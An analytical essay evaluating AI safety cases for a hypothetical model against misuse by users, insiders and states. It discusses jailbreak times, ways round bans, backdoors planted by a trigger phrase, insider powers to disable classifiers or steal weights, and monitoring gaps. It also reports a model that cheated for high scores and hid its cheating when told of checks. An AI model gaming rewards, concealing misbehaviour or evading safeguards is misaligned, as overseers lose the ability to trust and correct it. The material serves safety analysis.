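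The calculation works only for slow harms. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes extortionists who stole data in bulk from a software company within hours of first gaining access. A one-month grace period would be useless against them. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open question.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using the model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone, and it announced the model's return on 30 June. The episode is good evidence that a developer can cut off access, but weaker evidence for the example's policy, under which the developer detects the problem through its own monitoring and acts without a government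 order.

### Whether testers are as good as attackers

Clymer and colleagues state this premise as a claim and support it. Red-teamers must on average be more competent than individual novices, have at least the same resources, and have good reason to try. The developer hires them for their skill, pays them for success, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and makes sure they own no shares in the company.

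A developer that uses skilled testers may have to conclude that its safeguards add very little delay. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but the UK government describes that as an increase from minutes to several hours. In 2026, AISI's researchers took six hours to defeat the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. That adds less than a working day to a project that lasts at least two weeks. Novices would probably take longer, but a developer has to measure the difference to rely on it in a safety case.

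Daily retraining could make the barrier much higher. If each jailbreak stopped working after three answers, an attacker would need 20 of them to get 60 answers. At six hours per jailbreak, that would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. But the developer can retrain only on jailbreaks it knows about. A red-teamer has to submit an answer to get credit for it, which reveals that the jailbreak worked. A real attacker submits nothing, so the developer finds out only if a classifier flags the conversation or somebody publishes, reports or sells the method. The example case lists these sources of information but not the assumption that they will reveal an attacker's private jailbreak within a day. M's auditor should add that assumption to the register.

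The measurements of effort are also rough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, describes a test in which red-teamers look for one technique that works on eight target questions. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer, and a technique that succeeds on at least six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. The testers report their own development time, and since their pay depends on success, they have little reason to track their hours carefully. An attacker may also need an answer to only one question, which is probably easier to get than answers to six.

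Safeguards can also change after the test. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's protections several times after AISI broke them, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version, and the released one may be better.

The restriction to novices is a more basic limitation. According to the example case, the model could push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular path. This claim is based on expert judgement of capability tests. If trained biologists could also use the model to cause that much harm, the case doesn't cover them, however good the red team is.

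### Whether one attacker's success spreads

The uplift model treats attempts as independent. Clymer and colleagues list this among six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". Sharing between attackers matters because someone who receives a working jailbreak needs almost no time to get past the safeguards, which raises their chance of success. If each attacker's chance stayed the same, links between attackers wouldn't change the expected number of successes, which is the sum of those chances.

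A large pool of users makes an early success more likely. If the time to find a jailbreak followed an exponential distribution with an average of 200 hours, the fastest of 20 testers would take about 10 hours and the fastest of 1,000 users about 12 minutes. Real searches need some minimum time, so the true difference is smaller. Once the fastest user publishes a method, other attackers no longer need an average of 200 hours.

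Clymer and colleagues' simulation of sudden failure covers a jailbreak that everyone can use. They acknowledge its weak point, the assumption that the jailbreak's release doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they make them. An easier method may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. A cautious developer could raise the number of attempts, a, in the part of the simulation after the release.

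Recent cyberattacks provide evidence that methods of misuse spread. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents carried out attacks largely by themselves. By September 2026, it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software reproduced much of the setup. In biology, one operator's platform served dozens of life scientists, so they didn't each have to work out how to get access to the model. Neither example involves a jailbreak suddenly becoming public, and a developer that simulates only that event could miss a service that gains a few customers a week.

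### What a ban costs

Clymer and colleagues state that the case needs a cautious estimate of how long a ban delays an attacker, which their second red team produces. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use. According to the paper, the developer needs to do this only once for a given set of identity checks. But how long it takes to get a new account also depends on who is selling accounts and at what price, so an old estimate can become too optimistic even if the checks stay the same.

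Anthropic banned the operator of the biology platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through subscriptions in new names. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Neither operator is a novice with less than $30,000, so these cases don't disprove an estimate for novices. But a novice can buy access from such an operator, who spreads the cost of each ban across all its customers, while the novice may lose only a few hours. A developer that wants to count bans as a barrier should measure how long a reseller's customer has to wait after a ban, as well as how long one person needs to open a new account.

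### Whether single requests reveal harmful work

The example safety case does not state the assumption that people use the model as intended, though its safeguards depend on it. Its classifiers check each request and its answer, and a user who makes several suspicious-looking requests is banned. The red team's score counts answers to requests that experts have already identified as harmful. Clymer and colleagues recognise that an innocent-looking question can produce a harmful answer, and they let red-teamers word their requests however they like. This covers disguised questions, but not a harmful project in which each answer is harmless by itself.

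Anthropic found a project of roughly that kind outside biology. A buyer in Russia used Claude to procure goods, probably for the country's government and defence industry. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked ordinary on its own.

The five biological cases in the same report are harder to judge, because even a reviewer who sees the whole project may not know its purpose.

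| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | The classifier blocked the requests |
| Bird flu in mammals | Early warning of pandemic strains | Deliberate creation of such strains | The classifier confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Weakened viruses | Viruses that better resist the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour |
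| Venom peptides | Painkillers and antidepressants | Incapacitating agents | The work went largely unimpeded |
| Redesigned toxins | New medicines | New toxic agents | The work went largely unimpeded |

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic was concerned partly because the work would take place at a military institute, a detail that other users might leave out of their requests. In the last two cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic had designed it. It is meant to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons away from novices, but these users were trained researchers studying new compounds.

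Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such technical fields, so it can't prevent the harm while allowing the benefits. Anthropic now considers programs for trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. For Fable 5, it has also widened the margin around harmful requests, so the classifiers block more benign and low-risk requests as a precaution. This catches more borderline questions, but it can't distinguish a harmful project from a benign one when both consist of the same questions.

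Even the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a researcher could describe the project honestly and still contribute to a weapon.

These cases are much stronger evidence that people don't always use the model as intended than that Claude has raised the risk of an attack. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but by Anthropic's own estimate, the help was mostly clerical and of limited value. Anthropic also says it doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

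M's developer could test the premise by asking trained biologists to carry out whole projects through ordinary accounts, using safe stand-ins for dangerous material. If the account team noticed only the projects that contained an obviously harmful request, branch B would need other evidence about who the users are and what they are working on.

### A template for arguing that a model can't help with cyberattacks

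An inability argument doesn't depend on bans or classifiers, but it still needs assumptions about what people will do with the model. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, show where these assumptions enter an argument about cyberattacks. Developers are meant to fill in the template with their own evidence.

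It starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises as a proxy, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer sets pass marks by estimating how people at each skill level would do. It then tries to get the model's best performance by improving the prompts, adding tools such as a web browser and retraining the model on relevant examples, a process called elicitation. A low score is evidence of inability only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got as much from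 the model as an attacker could.

Goemans and colleagues give many of the reasons to doubt this assumption. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick exercises the model does badly on. Scores on separate tasks may not reflect what the model can do when someone combines the tasks. Attackers may keep improvements secret, and a state may have better training data than the testers. For the last two problems, Goemans and colleagues suggest a cautious pass mark in their template, but they don't specify how large the margin should be.

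The template also leaves three claims "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". The claim that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel is true by definition. The other two could be false. One is that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are the only aspects of the proxy that matter, and the other is that the testers have identified all the important reasons why a model might score below its real ability.

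The claim about the proxy needs support because an attacker may have more time than the test allows. If a model solves an exercise in 5% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and see which one worked has a 99.4% chance of success (1 − 0.95^100). Unless the pass mark reflects how many attempts an attacker can make, the developer may have shown only that the model is unlikely to succeed for someone who makes few attempts.

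Another assumption is that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues give this as a reason to test at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning seems sound for the skill an attack requires, but it applies less well to scale. A tool that is too confusing for a beginner may still let an expert attack 50 companies in the time it used to take to attack five. They acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that covers more frequent and larger attacks.

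The inability argument may no longer hold for the strongest models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 could clearly attack poorly protected networks, although it failed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A developer of such a model could use the template for targets the model is unable to attack, but would need a safeguard argument for the rest.

### What 832 banned accounts show about attackers

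*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

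The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This is a problem for any safety case that defines its adversary mainly by skill, as both the example case and the cyber template do. However, the score is Anthropic's judgement of how concerning an account was and doesn't measure damage.

The study also supports the concern about testing tasks separately. The attacker behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. This attacker stood out because the software around Claude let it carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. A developer could test the model on each stage and still underestimate what the stages achieve together. Four-fifths of the attackers in the study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's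 tool for letting the model write and run programs, so a test in a plain chat window would not resemble how most of them worked.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are doing riskier things, but concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could in principle explain all of it, because the share would have risen this much with the same mix of attackers if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others.

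#### The attackers nobody detected

The study covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it probably underrepresents careful attackers. Suppose 900 careless attackers and 100 careful ones used a model, and the developer caught 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful. It would ban 730 accounts, of which only ten, or 1.4%, would belong to careful attackers. Of the 270 attackers it missed, a third would be careful.

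This could also distort the finding about skill. If the most skilled and dangerous attackers are the best at avoiding detection, they are missing from the data, and skill will look less closely related to risk than it is. The true correlation might be well above 0.28, but we can't tell from the banned accounts.

Anthropic selected the biological cases as notable, so they also give limited evidence of how common worrying research is. Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts in 30 days through a wider search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. That search gives better evidence, but only about users whose institutions Anthropic could recognise.

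A developer shouldn't use its number of bans as the number of attempts in an uplift model. It can estimate attempts better by having testers imitate different kinds of attackers on the live service and counting how many the account team catches. If the team catches one in ten testers who imitate careful attackers, ten bans of careful attackers would suggest about 100 such attackers in total. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the testers imitate real attackers, and the developer has to base the imitation on attackers it has already caught.

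## The assumption that insiders can be trusted

The people who ban M's malicious users, run the classifier, guard the weights and write up the tests are all insiders with access to M. M's assumption register has two rows about insiders, one on the employees who approve copies of the weights and one on the people who produce the evidence, but insiders can break more of the argument than those rows cover.

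### Five powers and the claims they threaten

Nobody can test the claim that staff are trustworthy until the developer lists what each of them could do. Five powers matter most.

| Power | Claims in M's case that it threatens | Evidence that would still look sound |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | C1 and C2; B for whoever gets the copy | The written access rules |
| Switching off safeguards | B1 and B2 | The classifier's 99% score on its test set |
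| Using an unrestricted internal version | C, that nobody has M outside the safeguards | Every test of the version customers use |
| Altering training so that M carries hidden behaviour | A, and B1 if the insider alters the classifier too | The trial with 80 volunteers |
| Shaping or withholding evidence | Any claim that rests on it | All of it |

Researchers have several of these powers for good reasons. Somebody has to run M without safeguards to measure what it can do, and somebody has to choose its training data. Because some insiders must have such powers, the developer has to claim that they won't misuse them, or that others would notice in time.

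Hidden behaviour is especially hard for an auditor to find. Suppose an engineer trains M to answer dangerous questions in full whenever a request contains a certain phrase. None of the 80 volunteers would have used the phrase, so the trial would still show that M gives little help. Repeating the trial with trained biologists wouldn't expose the problem either, because they wouldn't know the phrase.

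An insider can shape the evidence without falsifying anything. A manager might decide that one bad result was a fluke and leave it out. One check is to show unpublished material to people who didn't write the argument. For its pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team, to its technical employees more broadly and to METR, and asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such readers can object if the public version misrepresents the full one, but they are unlikely to find a result that was left out of every draft.

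Some powers are more dangerous when one person holds them all. An engineer who switches off the classifier leaves a record that a colleague may read, unless the engineer can also edit the logs. An auditor should therefore list powers by person as well as by system, and look for anyone who could both make a claim in the safety case false and remove the evidence.

### Whether ordinary oversight stops insiders

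Google DeepMind's scheming inability case addresses the risk that Gemini 2.5 Pro might secretly pursue goals its developers didn't intend, but one step relies on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary oversight stops people, and AI systems get comparable oversight, then a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not that stealthy. If the claim about people were true, developers would also have little reason to worry about insiders.

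DeepMind labelled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind's paper provides no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies for it. It offers only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, which the reviewers call "an intuitive analogy". The claim also omits the exception for the most skilled employees, the insiders a developer should worry about most.

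The reviewers couldn't tell what "default oversight" consists of, because DeepMind didn't specify who reviews changes, who can approve them, how quickly anyone can intervene or who can shut the system down. Without these details, nobody can check whether a particular company has the oversight the argument needs. On first reading, the reviewers also noticed that the case, though presented as an inability argument, relies on people watching the model, which makes it partly a safeguard argument.

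The two main counter-examples are software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary controls without unusual stealth, and it reached a system where a single change could do great damage.

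Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, about 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

#### What accidents show about deliberate acts

Both events were accidents, but they are relevant to sabotage because a person who wanted the damage could have used the same access to make the same change. Colleagues who miss an honest mistake will probably also miss a disguised attack. A saboteur can choose the worst moment and won't help with the repair. The DeepMind reviewers suggest that an intentional compromise of Google's infrastructure could be orders of magnitude worse than the CrowdStrike outage, although they give no estimate.

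Accidents don't show how often insiders will try to cause harm. Everyone makes mistakes, but very few employees want to cause a disaster. A saboteur also has to know which change would do the damage, whereas a person who causes an accident doesn't. The two events are therefore good evidence against the claim that insiders "cannot" cause such damage, but almost no evidence about how likely deliberate harm is.

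They are also a poor guide to detection. Companies notice within minutes when computers crash or money disappears. If someone switched off M's classifier, M would keep answering normally and customers would have no reason to complain. The Next Web reported a closer comparison, in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on contractor platforms. That was an accident too, but it shows how long an insider who made the same change on purpose might have gone unnoticed.

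The reviewers only briefly mention a third case, which is the most relevant because it was deliberate. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after its trader Jérôme Kerviel hid enormous bets behind fictitious trades. The reviewers class this as an oversight failure that didn't require exceptional stealth. That is debatable, since Kerviel used deception to get past the bank's controls. But he was one employee under ordinary oversight, and the loss was far above the reviewers' threshold.

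A single counter-example refutes a claim that something can't happen. DeepMind could replace its claim with one about how rarely insiders cause severe harm under a specified set of controls. The new claim may well be true, but it would need evidence about those controls.

### Deliberately engineered misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report directly addresses the possibility that someone alters a model's training. It counts a model as misaligned if the model's internal processing could influence its answers in ways that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic calls misalignment "naturally emerging" if nobody caused it on purpose, and "engineered" if a person or an AI did, for example by poisoning the training data.

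Its Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, so the rest of the analysis can cover only misalignment that emerges naturally. Anthropic gives two reasons. The current training process makes it hard to insert a capable backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) undetected. Self-interest also makes it unlikely that anyone would want to engineer misalignment that leads to a catastrophe.

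#### Whether anyone would detect a backdoor

thezvi worries that the first reason is wrong but doesn't want to discuss the details in public. That is understandable, but it leaves readers with an objection they can't assess.

An experiment in the same risk report gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase high scores by any means. The model cheated significantly less when the exercise was presented as a test for cheating. If told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. It still looked well aligned when nothing suggested that anyone was scoring it. Deliberate training can therefore produce bad behaviour that is absent in some settings, including some where a developer would look for it.

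This doesn't show that an insider could sneak such a behaviour into a released model. The researchers weren't trying to hide anything, and they knew what to look for. In a better test of Claim 8, one team would plant hidden behaviours in some copies of a model, using only the access an ordinary engineer has. A second team would then try to find them without knowing which copies were affected.

An insider could alter training by changing the software that runs it, so Anthropic's checks on its own code also matter. According to thezvi, Claude Opus 4.8 now reviews proposed code changes, which suggests to him that humans no longer do most of this work. Unlike people, a model can read every change, but its record of catching honest mistakes is weak evidence that it would catch changes disguised by someone who works with it every day.

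Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. The company calls this goal "eyes on everything", and thezvi judges that it is not close to implementing all of its planned measures. Until the logs are complete, Anthropic can't treat a lack of alarms as strong evidence that nobody has tampered with training.

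#### Which insiders the motive argument leaves out

The argument about self-interest covers people who intend a catastrophe, but not someone who plants a flaw for a smaller purpose. thezvi objects that a person could easily introduce a flaw for one reason and cause something much worse. For example, an engineer might train M to ignore its restrictions for a friend's biotechnology company, meaning only to do a favour. Anyone who learned of the exception could then get help with a weapon.

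Self-interest can even be the motive. A model that secretly favours one person's instructions would be valuable to that person, particularly if governments and other companies relied on it. An ambitious executive might want one without wishing anybody harm. The argument also doesn't cover people who act out of conviction or because a state has threatened them.

Claim 8 also covers only one of the five powers. Someone skilled enough to alter a model's training without detection is probably also one of the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's security standard excludes from its scope. So readers get a rating of "low" for what such a person might do to the training, but no assurance about what they might do with the weights.

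Anthropic treats the total risk from misalignment as a sum that includes the risk from engineered misalignment, so the total can't be smaller than that part. If engineered misalignment is rated "low", the total can't be "very low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" overall, before settling on "low". thezvi points out this conflict. Anthropic's final rating is consistent with Claim 8, but "very low" would have required a stronger argument about insiders.

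### How long insider theft goes unnoticed

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software in its supercomputing data centres. According to the indictment, as summarised by the U.S. Department of Justice, he began copying trade secrets to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, by which time he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files. A later indictment put the number above 1,000.

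Ding also pursued business in China while he still worked for Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a startup there offered him the job of chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded another company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either.

Google did not learn of Ding's outside business until the last days of 2023, when it found out that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Security staff then reviewed surveillance footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December while he was away.

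That was about 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last one in the series. Google's systems may have recorded some of the copying, but nobody stopped it during the year it went on. M's safety case is valid for twelve months, so a theft like this could begin after the developer approved the case and still be undiscovered when it expired.

#### What the courts decided

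In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that they would benefit the Chinese government.

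On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge called the theft systematic and brazen, and said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect its seriousness, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

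Another engineer, Peter Kisang Kim, took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom shortly before leaving and then used them at a Chinese startup. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to eight months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Both men received less than a year, which is relevant to a developer that counts on the law to deter its staff, though two cases can't establish a pattern.

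The partial acquittal also weakens the idea that self-interest keeps insiders trustworthy. The court upheld the finding that Ding stole from his employer, but not the finding that he meant to serve a government. His own business prospects would have been a sufficient motive for the theft.

#### What the cases say about careful insiders

Ding was not a careful thief. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* describes his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding's behaviour was more blatant than in other cases because he had sought investors and advertised Google's technology to them. An insider who doesn't seek publicity could take longer to find. Thieves who are never found don't appear in the court record, so its detection times probably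 understate how long thieves go undetected.

However, a frontier model would be harder to steal than the documents and other files Ding copied. Those could leave a network a few at a time, while limits on outgoing data are more likely to catch something as large as a model's weights. Ding's case is a closer guide to the theft of smaller secrets, such as the design of a classifier or a training method.

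AI developers have also learned of serious failures from outsiders. A tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors' stolen key. The company's models also carried out intrusions during security tests, and the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. No insider caused those intrusions, but a developer that overlooks what its models do on its own test systems may also overlook what an employee does there. Companies rarely publicise the cases their own monitoring catches early, so the public record probably makes internal detection look worse than it is.

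### Limiting what one person can do

A developer can make the argument depend less on anyone's honesty by giving fewer people access. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 employees can copy M's weights and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 1%. If only 20 employees can copy them, it falls to about 0.02%. The reduction would be smaller if those 20 were senior people whom a thief or a foreign state would most want to recruit.

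Two-person approval can fail when only one of the two people is dishonest, because the other may not check the request. If each employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a thief, independently of the others, the chance that a given pair are both thieves is one in ten billion. But if approvers accept 30% of requests without checking them, a dishonest colleague succeeds 30% of the time, and the rule reduces the risk by only about two-thirds. According to prosecutors, the employee who scanned Ding's badge was an intern acting at his request. Junior staff may find it hard to refuse a senior colleague, so the person who makes a request shouldn't be able to choose who approves it. The developer can also test approvers by occasionally sending them requests they should reject and counting how many they approve.

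Logs need to be beyond the control of the people they record. Google had its surveillance recordings all along, but its staff learned about the badge only after they had another reason to look. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of the logs routinely. Logging works better for some powers than for others. If the developer learns from a log that an engineer switched off M's classifier, it can switch the classifier back on within minutes, but if it learns of a theft of weights a week later, it can't get the weights back.

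Vetting before hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked for several other technology companies and started copying files about three years after joining Google. Later checks might have found his Chinese companies, but repeated vetting produces many false alarms. Consider a check that catches half of all thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. In a company with 5,000 employees and one thief, it would flag about 50 honest employees. A developer that treated everyone flagged as a suspect would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

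#### The objection that secrecy hides danger

Researchers who have to wait for approvals under these measures run fewer experiments, including safety experiments. Staff also look for ways around slow controls. The DeepMind reviewers list skipped permission checks and overly broad access among the ways ordinary engineers might unintentionally create dangerous conditions.

A less obvious drawback of restricting access is that fewer people can notice and report a danger. Suppose that each employee who can see a flawed test result has a 5% chance of recognising the flaw and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99% with 100 such employees, but 40% with ten. A developer that cut access this way to prevent theft would make it much easier for a manager to suppress the result. Measures against most of the powers in the table would thus strengthen the last one.

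The best reply is that a developer can restrict who copies the weights without restricting who reads test results. Hundreds of employees can read M's test results and add doubts to the safety case while only 20 can copy its weights. Anthropic followed this approach when it decided to show its redacted text to technical employees in general. The DeepMind reviewers also want safety cases to come from a no-blame culture in which people accept challenge as healthy. Employees will need such a culture to report their own manager's omissions.

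The reply works less well for some powers. To notice that M behaves strangely, a researcher may have to use an unrestricted version, which is the access a malicious insider would want. The developer can keep these sessions on isolated machines and log them, but it can't let researchers look for a danger without also giving them the ability to exploit it. Documents about M's design also become easier to steal when more people can read them, as Ding's case shows.

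The delays needn't be equally serious everywhere. Staff rarely need to copy a model's weights or switch off a customer-facing safeguard, so requiring a second approval for those actions causes little delay and protects several claims. Engineers may change training data many times a day, and careful approval of every change could nearly halt their work. For training data, the developer might review a random sample of changes in depth and keep an unalterable record of the rest, so that investigators can trace a hidden behaviour if one is found. The developer would then have to state in the safety case that it expects to discover some tampering only afterwards.

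M's developer could measure how well all this works by asking a few employees to misuse each power in a harmless way, without warning their colleagues, and timing how long it takes someone to challenge them. A two-day delay would be acceptable if the misuse involved a classifier on a little-used test system, but far too long if it involved copying the weights. The developer could then replace the assumption that insiders are honest with a claim about how quickly others would catch a dishonest one. The results wouldn't cover the executives who commission the exercise. Someone who controls the approvals, the logs and the final text of the safety case has every power in the table, and only people outside that person's authority can check how they use it.

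## What users, insiders and states each invalidate

A user who fools M's classifier, an engineer who copies M's weights and a state that recruits the engineer each invalidate a different part of the developer's argument. The argument has to hold against all three because the developer said that "anyone's" attack counted.

| | Malicious user | Insider | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | A customer's account | Whatever the job requires, from a rating platform to the weights | A customer's account, plus anything its recruits can reach |
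| Resources | One person's money and spare time, or a small group's | One person's, plus the employer's own systems | Up to 1,000 people and $1 billion for one operation |
| Patience | Days to months | As long as the job lasts | Years |
| Aims | Help with an attack, or money | Money, revenge, conviction, a favour, or escape from a threat | The model itself, secrets, military advantage |
| Fear of being caught | Low for a ban, high for an arrest | High, because of the job, the career and prison | Low for staff working from home soil, higher for exposure of a secret method |

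The state has the resources of RAND's top class of attacker. In a press release about its study, RAND (2024) gave the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success and the most capable state more than 80%.

Insiders start closest to the weights but also have the most to lose, so the developer can deter some of them by making detection likely. This works less well against states, because their hackers are rarely tried abroad. But a state risks losing a technique if a victim discovers it and warns others. RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out their best-resourced operations infrequently. This is somewhat reassuring while a developer's model is an ordinary target, but less so as the model becomes one of the most valuable things a state could steal.

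The three groups overlap. In February, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers. It also offered models without classifiers on classified US government networks, to as many authorised users as it could serve, and noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. These users are vetted customers, but the classifiers protect against them no better than against an employee. States also act as ordinary users. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. An auditor should therefore group people by what they can access, rather than by job title or nationality.

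### The tree for M against each adversary

The top claim about M holds if M gives little help (branch A). It also holds if safeguards stop those who try to get that help (branch B) and nobody has M outside the safeguards (branch C). In the table below, a branch falls if the adversary can make it false or if the developer has no real evidence that it holds against that adversary. A branch is weakened if only some of the evidence still counts.

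| Adversary | Branch A | Branch B | Branch C | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained user | Stands | Weakened by repeated attempts | Stands | Stands, on A alone |
| Trained user | Falls, because the trial had no biologists | Weakened, most of all on business accounts | Stands | Weakened |
| Insider on an unfiltered route | Stands only if the insider is untrained | Falls | Falls, though nobody has copied the weights | Depends on A |
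| Insider who can reach the weights | Stands until someone skilled uses or retrains the copy | Falls for whoever gets the copy | Weakened by a careless or dishonest second approver | Weakened; falls if a copy reaches someone skilled |
| State | Falls, because the trial covered neither experts nor a retrained M | Weakened for a state's users; falls for a stolen copy | Falls, because the monitoring would probably miss the theft | Falls |

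The developer's evidence is best for untrained users, where it matters least because the top claim would hold even if the classifier failed completely. A better classifier therefore adds little to the argument about untrained users. It adds much more to the argument about trained users, which otherwise relies only on the account team.

Each "stands" also assumes that nobody has falsified the evidence.

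Branch A fails against a state partly because a thief can train the model further. Anthropic removed some of Claude Opus 4.6's training data to make the model less dangerous, but concedes in its February report that a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training. When branch A fails this way, the developer hasn't found out how much M would help a state, and it may not help much.

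The state in the last row may also be the developer's own. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to take the weights in secret, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have used state power against targets at home. M's two-person rule gives little protection if officers can compel both approvers.

### How one excluded attacker can dominate the total

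A developer might reply that it can leave out the last row because theft by a state is unlikely. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much the safeguards achieve when nobody steals the model.

Suppose M's safeguards leave 5% of its uplift available to attackers, and there is a 10% chance that someone steals the weights, which leaves all of it available. Both figures are invented. The expected share is the result without a theft times its probability, plus the result with one times its probability:

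0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.045 + 0.1 = 14.5%

If the developer excluded the thief, it would report 5%, about a third of the expected share. Theft is unlikely but accounts for 69% of that share. In this example, theft contributes more than everything else once its probability p exceeds 4.8%, the solution to p = 0.05 × (1 − p).

By the same sum, reducing the chance of theft would help more than improving the safeguards. Halving the chance of theft would bring the expected share just below 10%. Halving what gets past the safeguards, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower it only to about 12%, and even perfect safeguards would leave it at 10%.

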